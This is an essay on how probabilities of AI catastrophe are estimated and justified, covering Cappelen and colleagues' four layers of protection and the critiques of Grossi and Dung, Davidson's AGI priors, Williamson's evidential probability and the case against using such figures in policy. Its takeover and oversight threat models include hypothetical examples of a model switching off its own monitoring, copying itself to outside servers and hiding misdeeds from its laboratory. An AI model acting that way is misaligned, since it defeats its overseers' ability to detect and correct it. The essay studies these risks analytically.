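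Rapid progress is weaker evidence of catastrophe than it looks, because people who expect AI to cure diseases also expected it to become very capable. Progress raises p(doom) mainly by removing one way to survive, which is that AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy anyone. If Ana had thought that had a probability of one half, ruling it out completely would only double her p(doom).

Three pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by ten will together multiply them by a thousand, if they don't overlap. But most of the public evidence about AI so far supports only small factors, and people disagree about their size, so the prior still makes a large difference.

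### Four layers of protection

One way to make progress is to split the question into parts that are easier to judge. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), do this by listing the ways in which humanity could survive. By doom they mean extinction, a drastic fall in the human population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. AI that governs humanity but leaves people a good deal of freedom doesn't count. They consider a period of a few thousand years, so their figures cover far more time than Hubinger's decade. They describe four layers of protection:

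- Technical plateau (T): scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau (C): humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment (A): extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight (O): some of these systems have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity survives if any one layer holds, so doom requires all four to fail:

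P(doom) = P(not-T) × P(not-C | not-T) × P(not-A | not-T and not-C) × P(not-O | not-T, not-C and not-A)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins in order, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. Their table shows what five imaginary people would conclude. Each number in the middle columns is the probability that a layer holds if all earlier ones have failed.

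| Person | T | C | A | O | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The figures in the table are correct, but two in the surrounding text are not. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of holding, and they put the resulting p(doom) between roughly 24% and 81%. The upper figure is right, since 0.95^4 is 0.81, but the lower one should be 32%, because 0.75^4 is 0.32. Multiplying by 0.75 a fifth time would give 24%. They also write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is the ratio for destruction, which the pessimist thinks more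 likely. The ratio for survival is about 3, since the strong optimist gives it 99.99% and the pessimist gives it 34%.

### The case for at least 5%

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist's figures are inappropriate because each layer has serious weaknesses. AI systems may learn to improve AI, and even if they never surpass human intelligence, millions of systems as capable as people could be dangerous once they run much of the economy and many weapons. Obstacles such as a shortage of training data may slow progress for decades, but a technical plateau would have to last for thousands of years to keep us safe. A ban requires governments to agree that the danger is real and to resist the rewards of racing ahead. Accidents might persuade them, as Three Mile Island helped stop the construction of nuclear plants in the United States, but no accident has yet led people to hold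 back a technology for a thousand years. Alignment has to withstand competition over resources and over who controls whom.

Cappelen and colleagues' main worry about oversight is that small risks accumulate. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 26% over 3,000 years. The total stays small if the yearly risk falls quickly enough. If it halves every decade from the same starting level, the total never goes much above 0.2%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the danger would return each time AI gained an ability that existing safeguards didn't cover.

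Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. That leaves at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge. To keep her p(doom) under 5%, she must think it more than 75% likely that alignment or oversight will work, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. They call this quite a strong attitude.

It is weaker than it sounds, because 75% is the combined probability for two layers, and 50% for each would be enough. The next table shows how likely each of the four layers must be to hold, if all are equally reliable, to produce a given p(doom).

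| P(doom) | Probability that each layer holds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 53% |
| 2% | 62% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

The weaknesses they describe are good reasons against assigning 90% to every layer but much poorer reasons against 62%, so they don't show that 2% is too low.

Svarc's *Defending Alignment* argues that the case against alignment is weaker still. Nation states have conflicting goals and seek power, but we don't conclude that they will destroy humanity. A father needs some power to look after his children, but that doesn't mean he should always want more. Svarc says that showing powerful AI to be dangerous requires an account of how conflict leads to destruction. In their response, Cappelen and colleagues say that states deter each other only when their strength is comparable, and that their points were meant to lower the probability of alignment, not to prove that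 it will fail. This dispute has a large effect on p(doom). If the moderate optimist raises her probability of alignment from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, her p(doom) falls from 6.25% to 1.25%.

### Whose probabilities the inputs are

Cappelen and colleagues write of "estimating" chances and "assigning" them to stories, which leaves open what kind of probability they mean. The coins suggest physical chances, since a coin's bias is a physical fact. Svarc reads the inputs as subjective probabilities. The multiplication rule doesn't settle the question, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability and so holds for chances, credences and evidential probabilities alike.

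The five rows of the table are best read as the credences of imaginary people. The rule shows what each of them is committed to, whether or not the evidence supports their starting figures. But Cappelen and colleagues also say that an optimist who dismissed the risk would have to be unreasonably confident. That is a claim about evidential probability, and only the weaknesses of the layers can support it. Their argument is mostly about how likely a ban or a technical barrier is in general, so its force depends on how plausible the listener already found such things, which is a question about P.

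It is also easy to put the wrong numbers into the formula. The second input is the probability that a ban fails given that no technical barrier exists, and the fourth assumes that everything else has failed. Suppose Ana can't decide between the strong optimist and the pessimist and thinks each equally likely to be right. Looking at each layer separately, she gives it (90% + 10%) / 2 = 50%, and by multiplying she gets 6.25%. But her p(doom) should be the average of theirs:

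0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 65.6% = 32.8%

The separate figures mislead her because each failure is evidence that the pessimist is right. If the technical barrier fails, the probability that the ban also fails rises from 50% to 82%. If both fail, the probability that alignment fails rises to about 89%, and if all three fail, the probability that oversight fails rises to about 90%. Multiplying 0.5 by these three probabilities gives 32.8% again. Real layers probably share causes of failure too. For example, governments too divided to agree on a ban might also be too divided to insist on careful oversight.

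### Dividing the layers differently

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone who is indifferent about every layer should arrive at more than 6.25%. The best way to supervise powerful AI may be to use other AI, and that works only if the supervising AI is aligned. He therefore divides oversight into a kind that depends on alignment, O1, and a kind that doesn't, O2. If alignment has failed, O1 has failed as well. Grossi gives the two kinds equal shares of oversight's 50%, which leaves 25% for O2. The probability that oversight fails is then 75%, and p(doom) is

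0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of 50%. In another version he divides oversight into three, because a ban on powerful AI is also a crude way of controlling it. This leaves only a third of the 50%, and p(doom) is 10.4%.

The calculation conflicts with its own assumptions. Grossi sets P(O1 | A) at 1 and P(O1 | not-A) at 0, so O1 works in exactly the cases where alignment does. Given that both plateaus have failed, alignment has a probability of 0.5, so O1 must also have 0.5. But if oversight as a whole has 0.5 and O1 is half of it, O1 has only 0.25.

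Several repairs are possible, and they give different answers. In the table, alignment keeps its 50% probability, and O1 works if and only if alignment does.

| Probability that O2 works if alignment fails | Overall probability of oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 75% | 6.25% |

If Grossi insists on 50% for oversight overall, O1 accounts for all of it and p(doom) is 12.5%. If he keeps 50% for oversight after alignment has failed, as Cappelen and colleagues' moderate optimist does, p(doom) is still 6.25%. His own figure requires the middle row, which indifference doesn't select.

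Part of his point holds. Anyone who gives oversight a 50% chance of working while imagining aligned AI as the supervisor should lower that estimate if alignment has failed. Ana mistakenly left hers unchanged when she looked at each layer separately. How far to lower it depends on how alignment fails. If only some powerful systems have destructive goals, the others could still do the supervising, so P(O1 | not-A) would be above 0.

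Grossi also points out that trying to build one layer can weaken another. Suppose an accident leads governments to attempt a ban, research loses its funding, and powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then understand it less well than if research had continued, and oversight would be less likely to work. The formula allows for this because its last input is conditional on the ban having failed, but someone estimating the inputs could easily overlook it.

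### Survival stories that nobody has thought of

Grossi considers adding a fifth layer for unknown ways humanity might survive. Giving it a 50% chance halves p(doom) to 3.1%. If that layer turns out to contain four different stories and each gets 50%, p(doom) falls to 0.39%. Ten extra layers at 50% would bring it down to 0.006%. He concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for giving p(doom) a number or even a range.

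The step from 3.1% to 0.39% shows the problem with reapplying the principle of indifference whenever we redescribe the possibilities. If unknown ways of surviving have a total probability of 50%, dividing them into four doesn't make them any more likely. To get 0.39%, that total would have to rise to 94%. P gives the unknown ways a total probability that doesn't change when someone draws up a longer list. This makes P coherent, unlike repeated indifference, but it doesn't determine what the total should be.

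Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, accepts that nobody can estimate a category whose contents are unknown, but draws a different conclusion. Because any list can be incomplete, listing ways to survive tends to make p(doom) too high, and listing ways to be destroyed tends to make it too low. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, says that most writers assume humanity survives and look for dangers, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume it doesn't and look for rescues. Any possibility missing from a list is then counted toward the assumed outcome.

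So Dung recommends making both lists. Suppose a forecaster gives 4% to destruction by AI systems with harmful goals and 2% to destruction through human misuse alone. Her p(doom) is then at least 6% and, if she shares the alignment fan's figures, at most 21.6%. If her lower bound exceeded her upper bound, she would know she had made a mistake. But the bounds hold only if the inputs are right, and missing a link between failures, as Ana did, can make the calculated upper bound too low.

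Dung's example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, each with its own goals, in which any system that tried to take over would have to face the others. In their response, Cappelen and colleagues agree to add this story and accept that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better invitation. He could stay away for a reason that isn't on the list, but that would be unusual.

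The comparison assumes what is in dispute. We can trust the list for the party because we know why people have missed hundreds of other parties. But nobody has seen whether a civilisation survives extremely powerful AI, so the claim that four or five stories cover most of the possibilities rests on how plausible each story seems beforehand.

### A catastrophe without precedent

Some people think that this makes every p(doom) worthless. A year without a catastrophe fits the hypothesis that AI will destroy humanity later as well as it fits the hypothesis that it never will, so the factor for that year is about 1 and everyone keeps their prior. No one has watched an asteroid end a civilisation either, but astronomers agree about gravity, so each measurement of an orbit pushes them all towards the same answer. People who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism, and they may even read the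 same event in opposite ways. When a new model finds thousands of security holes, one person sees a weapon and another sees a chance to repair the software.

One could reply that the quiet record is only a small part of what we know. Imagine a planet that no large object has ever struck, whose inhabitants see something the size of a moon heading straight for them. They know enough physics to predict what will happen, so they would be wrong to call the probability of extinction unknowable. People who argue about AI also appeal to what they know about algorithms, companies and governments, and others can check much of it.

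The reply is right that E=K counts all of this as evidence. A laboratory's catching its models hiding small misdeeds, or failing to catch them, is more probable on some hypotheses about how AI will turn out than on others. But the planet's inhabitants are confident because of a theory they have tested on many smaller objects, and we have no comparably good theory of what goals powerful AI systems will have.

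The argument from the quiet record also proves less than its defenders think. The green and grue hypotheses fit our observations of emeralds equally well, yet we still predict that emeralds will be green. The lack of evidence favouring either hypothesis matters more with AI, because no prior preference there is as firm as the one for green. Most people find "humanity always keeps control" and "humanity eventually loses it" both quite plausible as they stand.

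People with different priors can still learn from the same events if they agree in advance what those events would mean. Say Ana and Ben agree that, if a catastrophe is coming, there is a 90% chance that AI systems will steal large sums of money or computing power within five years, and otherwise a 30% chance. If five years pass without such a theft, they should each multiply their odds of catastrophe by 0.1 / 0.7, or 1/7. Ana's probability falls from 50% to 12.5%, and Ben's from 1% to 0.14%. Her odds are still 99 times his, but the gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 49 points to about 12. However, agreeing on the 90% and the 30% may be as hard as agreeing on p(doom).

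### A prior for the arrival of AGI

Forecasts of when AI will match people show what happens when evidence does bear on the question. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asked what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort went into the research each year and that it hadn't yet produced AGI.

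The simplest method treats every year of research as a trial with the same unknown probability of producing AGI. Laplace's rule of succession initially treats all values of that probability as equally likely. After n years without AGI, it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for the next year. After 64 such years, the probability of 16 more is 65/81, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. Davidson rejects this method because it gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research.

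He replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, favouring values between 1/1000 and 1/100. With 1/300, the probability of success after n failures is 1/(300 + n), and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. He chose this range by considering how long other ambitious technologies took, so his prior already includes some knowledge of history. In Williamson's terms, it is the intrinsic prior conditionalised on a small part of what he knew, whereas an evidential probability is conditionalised on all of it. Davidson called his figures "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances" and expected people to update them.

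The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. With Davidson's central first-trial probability, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% if the trials are years, 8% if they are amounts of research work and 15% if they are increases in computing power. Averaging over such choices, he arrived at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objects that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and so can't have a sensible probability. But in Davidson's favoured version, a first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to a 50% chance that AGI takes more than 300 years of effort, which one can judge directly without using the phrase.

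By the end of 2025, five more years had passed without AGI. In the version with 1/300, this lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%, because that version updates only on the failure to build AGI. Forecasters who followed what AI systems could do, such as those at the AI Futures Project, raised their estimates sharply.

Progress in AI is evidence about when AGI will arrive, because AI that solves research-level mathematics in 2026 is much more likely if AGI is ten years away than if it is three hundred. Suppose the evidence since 2021 is ten times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Davidson's 8% then becomes 47%, and the ends of his range become 9% and 69%. Five years of progress would have changed the estimate more than his choice of trials did, but the estimate would still depend on the prior. The same progress is much weaker evidence about whether humanity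 will survive AGI, because its probability depends much less on whether we will.

### Bounds on p(doom)

The firmest comparisons follow from the probability axioms. Doom requires every layer to fail, so a person's p(doom) can't be higher than the probability they give to any one layer failing. Someone who thinks a technical plateau is 80% likely must therefore put p(doom) at 20% or lower.

The prior also counts against figures near either end of the scale, though this argument relies on judgment as well as the axioms. Moving from 50% to Yampolskiy's 99.99% takes evidence about 10,000 times as likely if catastrophe will happen as if it won't, and moving to the strong optimist's 0.01% takes equally strong evidence in the other direction. The known evidence is nowhere near that strong. Without it, reaching either figure requires an extreme prior, like the one against grue emeralds. But survival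 and catastrophe are both broad hypotheses that could come true in many ways, and neither depends on an arbitrary date or an odd definition, so it is hard to see what would justify starting out almost certain of one of them.

The four layers also make very low figures hard to justify. Anyone whose p(doom) is 0.01% can give at most a 0.015% probability to the pessimist's row of the table being right, because the chance of catastrophe in that row is 65.6%. For a p(doom) of 1%, the limit is about 1.5%. Someone who has heard the arguments about goals, races and fading oversight can reasonably think the pessimist is wrong, but being more than 99.98% sure of it would take knowledge that nobody seems to have.

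Between those extremes, the prior doesn't single out a figure. It doesn't establish the 5% that Cappelen and colleagues offer as a minimum, because a 62% chance of each layer holding gives 2%, and their arguments don't rule out 62%. Nor does it yield 6.25%, 9.4% or 3.1%, since each depends on how someone chose to divide the possibilities. Going from 2% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 12. Two people who know the same things could differ by that much merely because one finds it more natural for humanity to lose control of its inventions.

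## Evidential probability compared with personal credence

Two people with the same knowledge can reach estimates of 2% and 20% if their priors differ, but disagreements about AI catastrophe usually have other causes as well. Suppose Clara puts the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 5%, and David puts it at 60%. What they disagree about depends on whether they are reporting evidential probabilities or personal credences.

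| | Credence | Evidential probability |
|---|---|---|
| "My p(doom) is 5%" is true if | the speaker is 5% confident of doom | the speaker's knowledge gives doom a probability of 5% |
| A sincere speaker can be wrong about | how confident she is | what she knows and how strongly it supports the prediction |
| The figure changes when | she becomes more or less confident | she gains or loses knowledge |
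| Two people who know the same things | may have different figures | have the same figure, if there is only one correct prior |

Sincere people are rarely far wrong about their own credences. Someone who says he is 90% sure that a shop is open, but won't walk five minutes to it without phoning first, is probably less sure than he thinks. It is much easier to be wrong about evidential probability, because the speaker has to be right about the world as well as about himself.

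A person's credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms, and coherence protects her from bets that are guaranteed to lose money. Suppose she gives a model a 30% chance of passing a test by June and a 20% chance of passing it by December. She should be willing to pay £30 for a ticket that pays £100 if the model passes by June, and to sell for £20 a ticket that pays £100 if it passes by December. If she does both, she loses at least £10 whatever happens. But coherence doesn't settle how likely she should think doom is, because 5% for doom and 95% for survival are coherent, and so are 60% and 40%. Evidential probabilities are always coherent because the intrinsic prior obeys the axioms, so a person with incoherent credences must have at least one that her evidence doesn't support. Coherent credences can also be unsupported by the evidence, as Williamson's example of a consistent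 Holocaust denier shows.

Credence and evidential probability can also come to differ as people forget their evidence. Many people remember their p(doom) but have forgotten the articles that led them to it. David's credence may stay at 60% after he has forgotten his reasons, but his evidential probability depends on what he still knows. That includes the fact that he once arrived at 60%, which is evidence for doom only as far as he has reason to trust his earlier judgment.

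Williamson holds that the probability that matters most in science is probability on the evidence, which makes knowledge a precondition of probability. He therefore rejects the view of some philosophers that credences make the older notion of knowledge unnecessary.

### Four reasons for the gap between 5% and 60%

Clara's 5% is odds of 1 to 19 and David's 60% is odds of 3 to 2, so his odds are 28.5 times hers. Suppose they meet to find out why their estimates differ.

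David used to work at an AI laboratory, and he knows that a model there switched off its own monitoring during a test. Clara doesn't. They agree that the incident is twice as probable if an AI catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, so her odds of catastrophe double when she learns of it. Until then, their different estimates could both have been right, each relative to what that person knew.

David has also read a leaked memo saying that another model had copied itself to outside servers. He took this as fact and tripled his odds. But the memo is a forgery, so its contents were never part of his evidence, however reasonable it was for him to trust it.

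David then doubled his odds for each of two alarming articles. Clara points out that the second only repeats the first. He knew what both articles said, but he misjudged how much support they gave to doom when taken together, so he has to undo one doubling.

| After correcting for | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 60% |
| Clara's missing knowledge | 9.5% | 60% |
| David's false belief | 9.5% | 33% |
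| David's misjudgement of support | 9.5% | 20% |

If Clara and David now know the same relevant things and have made no other mistakes, the remaining gap comes from their priors. David's odds are still about 2.4 times Clara's, and discussing the evidence further won't change that. Both figures may be correct if more than one prior is permissible, but otherwise at least one is still wrong.

Someone who recognises only credences can correct fewer of David's mistakes. She can tell him that he has counted one article twice, because his own conditional probabilities imply that it adds nothing the second time. But until somebody exposes the memo, she has no grounds to criticise his certainty that the model copied itself, because his credences were coherent and he updated them correctly on what he was certain of.

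People often say "we just have different priors" long before they have ruled out the other causes in such a table. The claim is hard to establish, because two people would first have to share everything they know that bears on the question. An outsider who hears only "5%" and "60%" cannot tell which of the four causes explains the difference.

### A published estimate and its assumptions

Outsiders can say more about a forecast when the forecaster lists his assumptions. In June 2025 a blogger published his reasons for a p(doom) of 2.76% by 2040. He started from eleven claims that contradict the usual argument for doom, gave probabilities to most of them, and combined these in a flowchart to get 30.63%. He then lowered this figure in three steps to account for history and other people's opinions.

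The table sorts his main premises into things he knew, things he guessed, and judgements of how strongly the known facts support other claims.

| Premise | Effect on his estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't outperform people at all significant cognitive tasks by 2040 | 15% probability | Judgement of support, from published arguments on both sides |
| Such an AI will share human interests by default | 40% probability | Judgement of support, from two studies of misbehaving models |
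| Researchers can align AI that far surpasses humans | 20% probability | Guess |
| If they succeed, the future will go well | 80% probability | Guess |
| Earlier predictions of humanity's doom failed | Multiplies by 0.75 | Known, but the 0.75 is a judgement of support |
| Superforecasters put the risk at about 0.12% | Multiplies by 0.2 | Not known, and probably false of superforecasters in general |
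| AI companies and governments think the risk is manageable | Multiplies by 0.6 | Guess, from the known fact that they are pressing ahead |

The judgements of support are the easiest to discuss. A year earlier, he had put the probability that AI would share human interests by default at about 60%. Moving from 60% to 40% implies that the new studies were 2.25 times as probable if AI does not share our interests by default as if it does. A critic who has read the studies can argue that this factor is too high or too low. The 80% is harder to dispute, since he says it rests only on intuition.

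The premise about superforecasters lowers the estimate most. The 0.12% comes from a 2023 study that compared people worried about AI with sceptics. A reader objected that the organisers had deliberately looked for sceptical forecasters, so the figure shows little about superforecasters as a whole. If so, the blogger treated a false belief as evidence, as David did with the memo. He could instead have used the superforecasters' median of 0.38% from the 2022 tournament, which he could know and which would have supported a similar adjustment. But superforecasters probably give low figures partly because earlier predictions of doom failed, and he had already adjusted for those failures.

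His calculation also contains a mistake. He calls 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 Bayes factors, which multiply odds, but he multiplied the probability by them:

0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276

A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.09, the product of the three factors, gives about 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%. The mistake makes little difference here, but someone who started at 90% would end up at 8.1% by his method and 45% by the correct one.

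He reports that he had put his p(doom) between 1% and 5% before he wrote the post. Both 2.76% and 3.8% lie in that range, so 2.76% may describe his credence well enough despite the mistake. But it is wrong as a claim about his evidence, given his own inputs. One reader suspected that he would have chosen different factors if he had started with a different figure. If so, the calculation describes an opinion he already held and gives nobody else a reason to share it. He himself warns readers about confirmation bias.

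Some of what he relied on is also out of date. In 2025 he could say that Amodei was almost the only head of an AI company who regularly talked about the risks. By late 2026 he would also have had to account for the public estimate by Hubinger, who works at Amodei's company, so anyone who adopts the factor of 0.6 today needs a new reason for it.

### Acting on a probability that one can't know

If Clara cannot always tell what her evidence is, she cannot always tell what it supports, but she already has a credence to act on. Critics can therefore object that evidential probability is useless as a guide, which is what people want it for. Williamson accepts that people want evidence to guide them in how to treat propositions, but replies that the objection counts against E=K only if another theory does better, and that rival theories also leave people unsure what their evidence is.

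The reply works against theories on which people should follow their evidence and that evidence is something in their own minds. It works less well against someone who says that people should act on their credences, because Clara can act on hers without knowing exactly what they are. But this advice guides her only in a weak sense, since telling her to be as worried as she already is doesn't help her work out how worried she ought to be.

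Williamson grants that calling this everyone's problem doesn't solve it. His answer concerns people's habits of acquiring knowledge and what they need the knowledge for. In his example of the biased job search, the man who must choose a candidate is negligent if he skims some of the applications. A secretary with no part in the decision can skim them in the same way without being negligent. Even the man choosing may not be negligent until he decides, because he could still go back and read everything properly.

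Having no opinions doesn't solve the problem either. Williamson compares it to keeping every promise by never making any. A person without beliefs has no defective ones, but people and other animals need knowledge to act on.

This can give some help to an official making a decision. Suppose she relies on the analyst who has the laboratory's test report. For that analyst, the right probability of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% if the report is genuine and 0.59% if it is a forgery. A safeguard would halve the probability of an attack that would cost £200 billion, so the safeguard is worth £100 million if the report is genuine and £590 million if it is a forgery.

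| Price of the safeguard | Worth buying if the probability exceeds | Decision at 0.1% | Decision at 0.59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | 0.05% | Buy | Buy |
| £300 million | 0.3% | Don't buy | Buy |
| £1 billion | 1% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

She doesn't need to know which probability is right at £50 million or £1 billion, but she does at £300 million, where the table shows that she should check whether the laboratory really sent the report. An analyst reading it out of curiosity would have no such reason to check.

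If she has no time to check, Williamson's reply isn't enough. She may sensibly decide to allow for a forgery, use 0.59% and buy the safeguard. If the report is in fact genuine, she is then acting on a figure that isn't her evidential probability, and his theory doesn't say when she should do so. He has defended his account of evidence against its rivals, but she still needs a rule for acting when she may be wrong about what she knows.

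### Knowledge that is itself probabilistic

The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that a credence can itself be knowledge. On her view, believing that it will probably snow just means having a high credence in snow, not having a belief about chances, frequencies or evidence.

MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, uses one of Moss's examples to explain what this adds. The organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the spectators climbed the fence to avoid paying. They are justified in having a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, a spectator picked at random, climbed it. A civil claim need only be more likely than not, yet it seems wrong to hold Elwood liable because of a statistic about the crowd. Moss's explanation is that nobody knows he is 60% likely to have climbed the fence, because he may be an exception to the statistic.

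If the statistic is all the organisers know about Elwood, Williamson's formula also gives 0.6, but it doesn't distinguish a 0.6 that amounts to knowledge from one that doesn't. That distinction would be useful for estimates of AI catastrophe. A forecaster might have a justified credence of 1% in catastrophe because so few new technologies have come close to causing one. Moss could say that this credence isn't knowledge unless the forecaster can rule out that AI is an exception.

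Moss's view also offers more direct guidance. Easwaran's (2018) review, which shares the title *Probabilistic Knowledge* with Moss's book, describes someone who knows that a restaurant is probably to the left. That knowledge makes it irrational for her to turn right, even though she doesn't know where the restaurant is. She doesn't also need to know how strong her evidence is. But she may still be unable to tell whether her credence amounts to knowledge, so Moss's view doesn't remove the difficulty of knowing what one knows.

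The main problem is that people can know only truths, and it is unclear what would make "the restaurant is probably to the left" true when the restaurant is either to the left or to the right. According to Easwaran, Moss answers with a form of expressivism, the view that such sentences express the speaker's credences rather than describe a fact.

MacFarlane illustrates the problem with a coin that he has tossed but not yet looked at. Suppose he knows that it is 0.5 likely to show heads. When he looks, he will know for certain whether it shows heads, and so will know that it isn't 0.5 likely to. The two claims about its likelihood contradict each other, so he can't know both. If he counts his present credence as knowledge, he has to say that his judgment after looking will be mistaken. MacFarlane prefers to say that the truth of such claims depends on the standpoint one assesses them from.

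Evidential probability doesn't face this problem, because the earlier 1/2 and the later 0 or 1 are relative to different knowledge. Clara's and David's probabilities are also relative to different knowledge before they talk. On Moss's view, if Clara knows that doom is 5% likely, David's 60% is false, even if he knows about a worrying test and she doesn't. On Williamson's view, each can be right about the probability given their own knowledge.

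MacFarlane also thinks it is a mistake to require these credences to be safe. Someone who holds a losing lottery ticket could easily have won, so it seems he could easily have been wrong in thinking "I probably lost". But it would be absurd to tell him that he doesn't know he probably lost. MacFarlane suggests that Moss drop the safety requirement here and find another way to exclude lucky credences.

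Moss and Williamson also treat ordinary knowledge differently. On Moss's view, Easwaran strictly knows that Paris is the largest city in Europe only if his credences leave no possibility that London is larger. He had checked several sources and still wasn't sure he could rule that out. Moss answers that ordinary talk of knowledge is loose, as when people say that a meeting starts at precisely three o'clock without meaning to the microsecond. Williamson can accept such talk as strictly true, because on his view Easwaran can know the claim, and its evidential probability can be 1, although Easwaran's credence is lower.

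### The case against using the numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on any figure for the risk of extinction from AI, whatever kind of probability it is. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, lists three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

- Induction from past cases works for car insurance, because insurers have records of many similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to lose control of a superhuman AI.
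- Deduction from a theory works for Sherlock Holmes, who puts the probability of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody has a theory of AI catastrophe that would allow such a calculation.
- Subjective estimates lack this kind of support, so the sceptic has to take the forecaster's judgment on trust.

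The essay then argues that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. For example, if a government bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, it should be able to explain the risk estimate behind the ban to the people the ban disadvantages.

This objection is stronger than the claim that no correct probability exists. Suppose there is one correct prior and, given everything the public knows, the evidential probability of catastrophe is 7%. The government still can't justify a ban by citing 7% if it can't show a sceptical citizen why the figure isn't 0.1%. E=K helps with part of the explanation, because the government can publish the facts it relies on, but not with the part that depends on how plausible a story seemed before anyone looked at the facts.

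Even a figure that everyone accepted might mislead. The essay gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who astonished experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. It argues that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the essay, is that p(doom) depends on what people do about the danger. The probability that a large asteroid will destroy humanity might be close to 0 because we would build a spacecraft to divert it, so the low probability is no reason not to build one. Similarly, an overall p(doom) of 1% could combine a 0.5% risk if the government regulates AI, which is 95% likely, with a 10.5% risk if it doesn't. A minister who decided against regulation because the risk was only 1% would raise it to 10.5%. She needs to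 compare P(h | K_S and regulation) with P(h | K_S and no regulation), and few published figures give either.

The essay's own conclusion, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, requires such a comparison. Another reader asked how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Someone can know that one policy is safer than another without knowing how dangerous either is, just as drivers can know that wearing a seat belt is safer without knowing their chance of dying in a crash. But then the cases for and against restricting AI need the same kind of support, and the essay puts the burden of justification mainly on those who want restrictions. Its advice to governments is easier to accept. They should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they can use forecasts of nearer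 milestones, which people can check.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn still wants experts to give numbers, but three of them instead of a single probability. An expert would divide 1 into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). "Belief" in catastrophe is C and "Plausibility" is C + I. For a star on his half-seen die, these are 1/6 and 4/6. The probability is C / (C + N), so it doesn't depend on how ignorant the expert is.

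Under this method, Clara and David could have the same Belief in doom but different probabilities. If her three parts are 0.003, 0.057 and 0.94, her probability is 0.003 / 0.06 = 5%. If his are 0.003, 0.002 and 0.995, his is 0.003 / 0.005 = 60%. They would then agree about the strength of the case for doom and disagree about the case against it. Lohn gives a similar example for two groups in a study whose estimates differed by a factor of 250. He recommends asking every expert how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers can help explain why two estimates differ.

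The method runs into difficulty when analysts combine estimates from several experts. In Lohn's example, two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. An analyst could treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, or as confidence that no catastrophe will happen. In the second case, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule removes it and divides the other two weights by 0.71 so that they sum to 1.

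| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | C, or Belief | N | I | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.958 | 0 | 0.042 |

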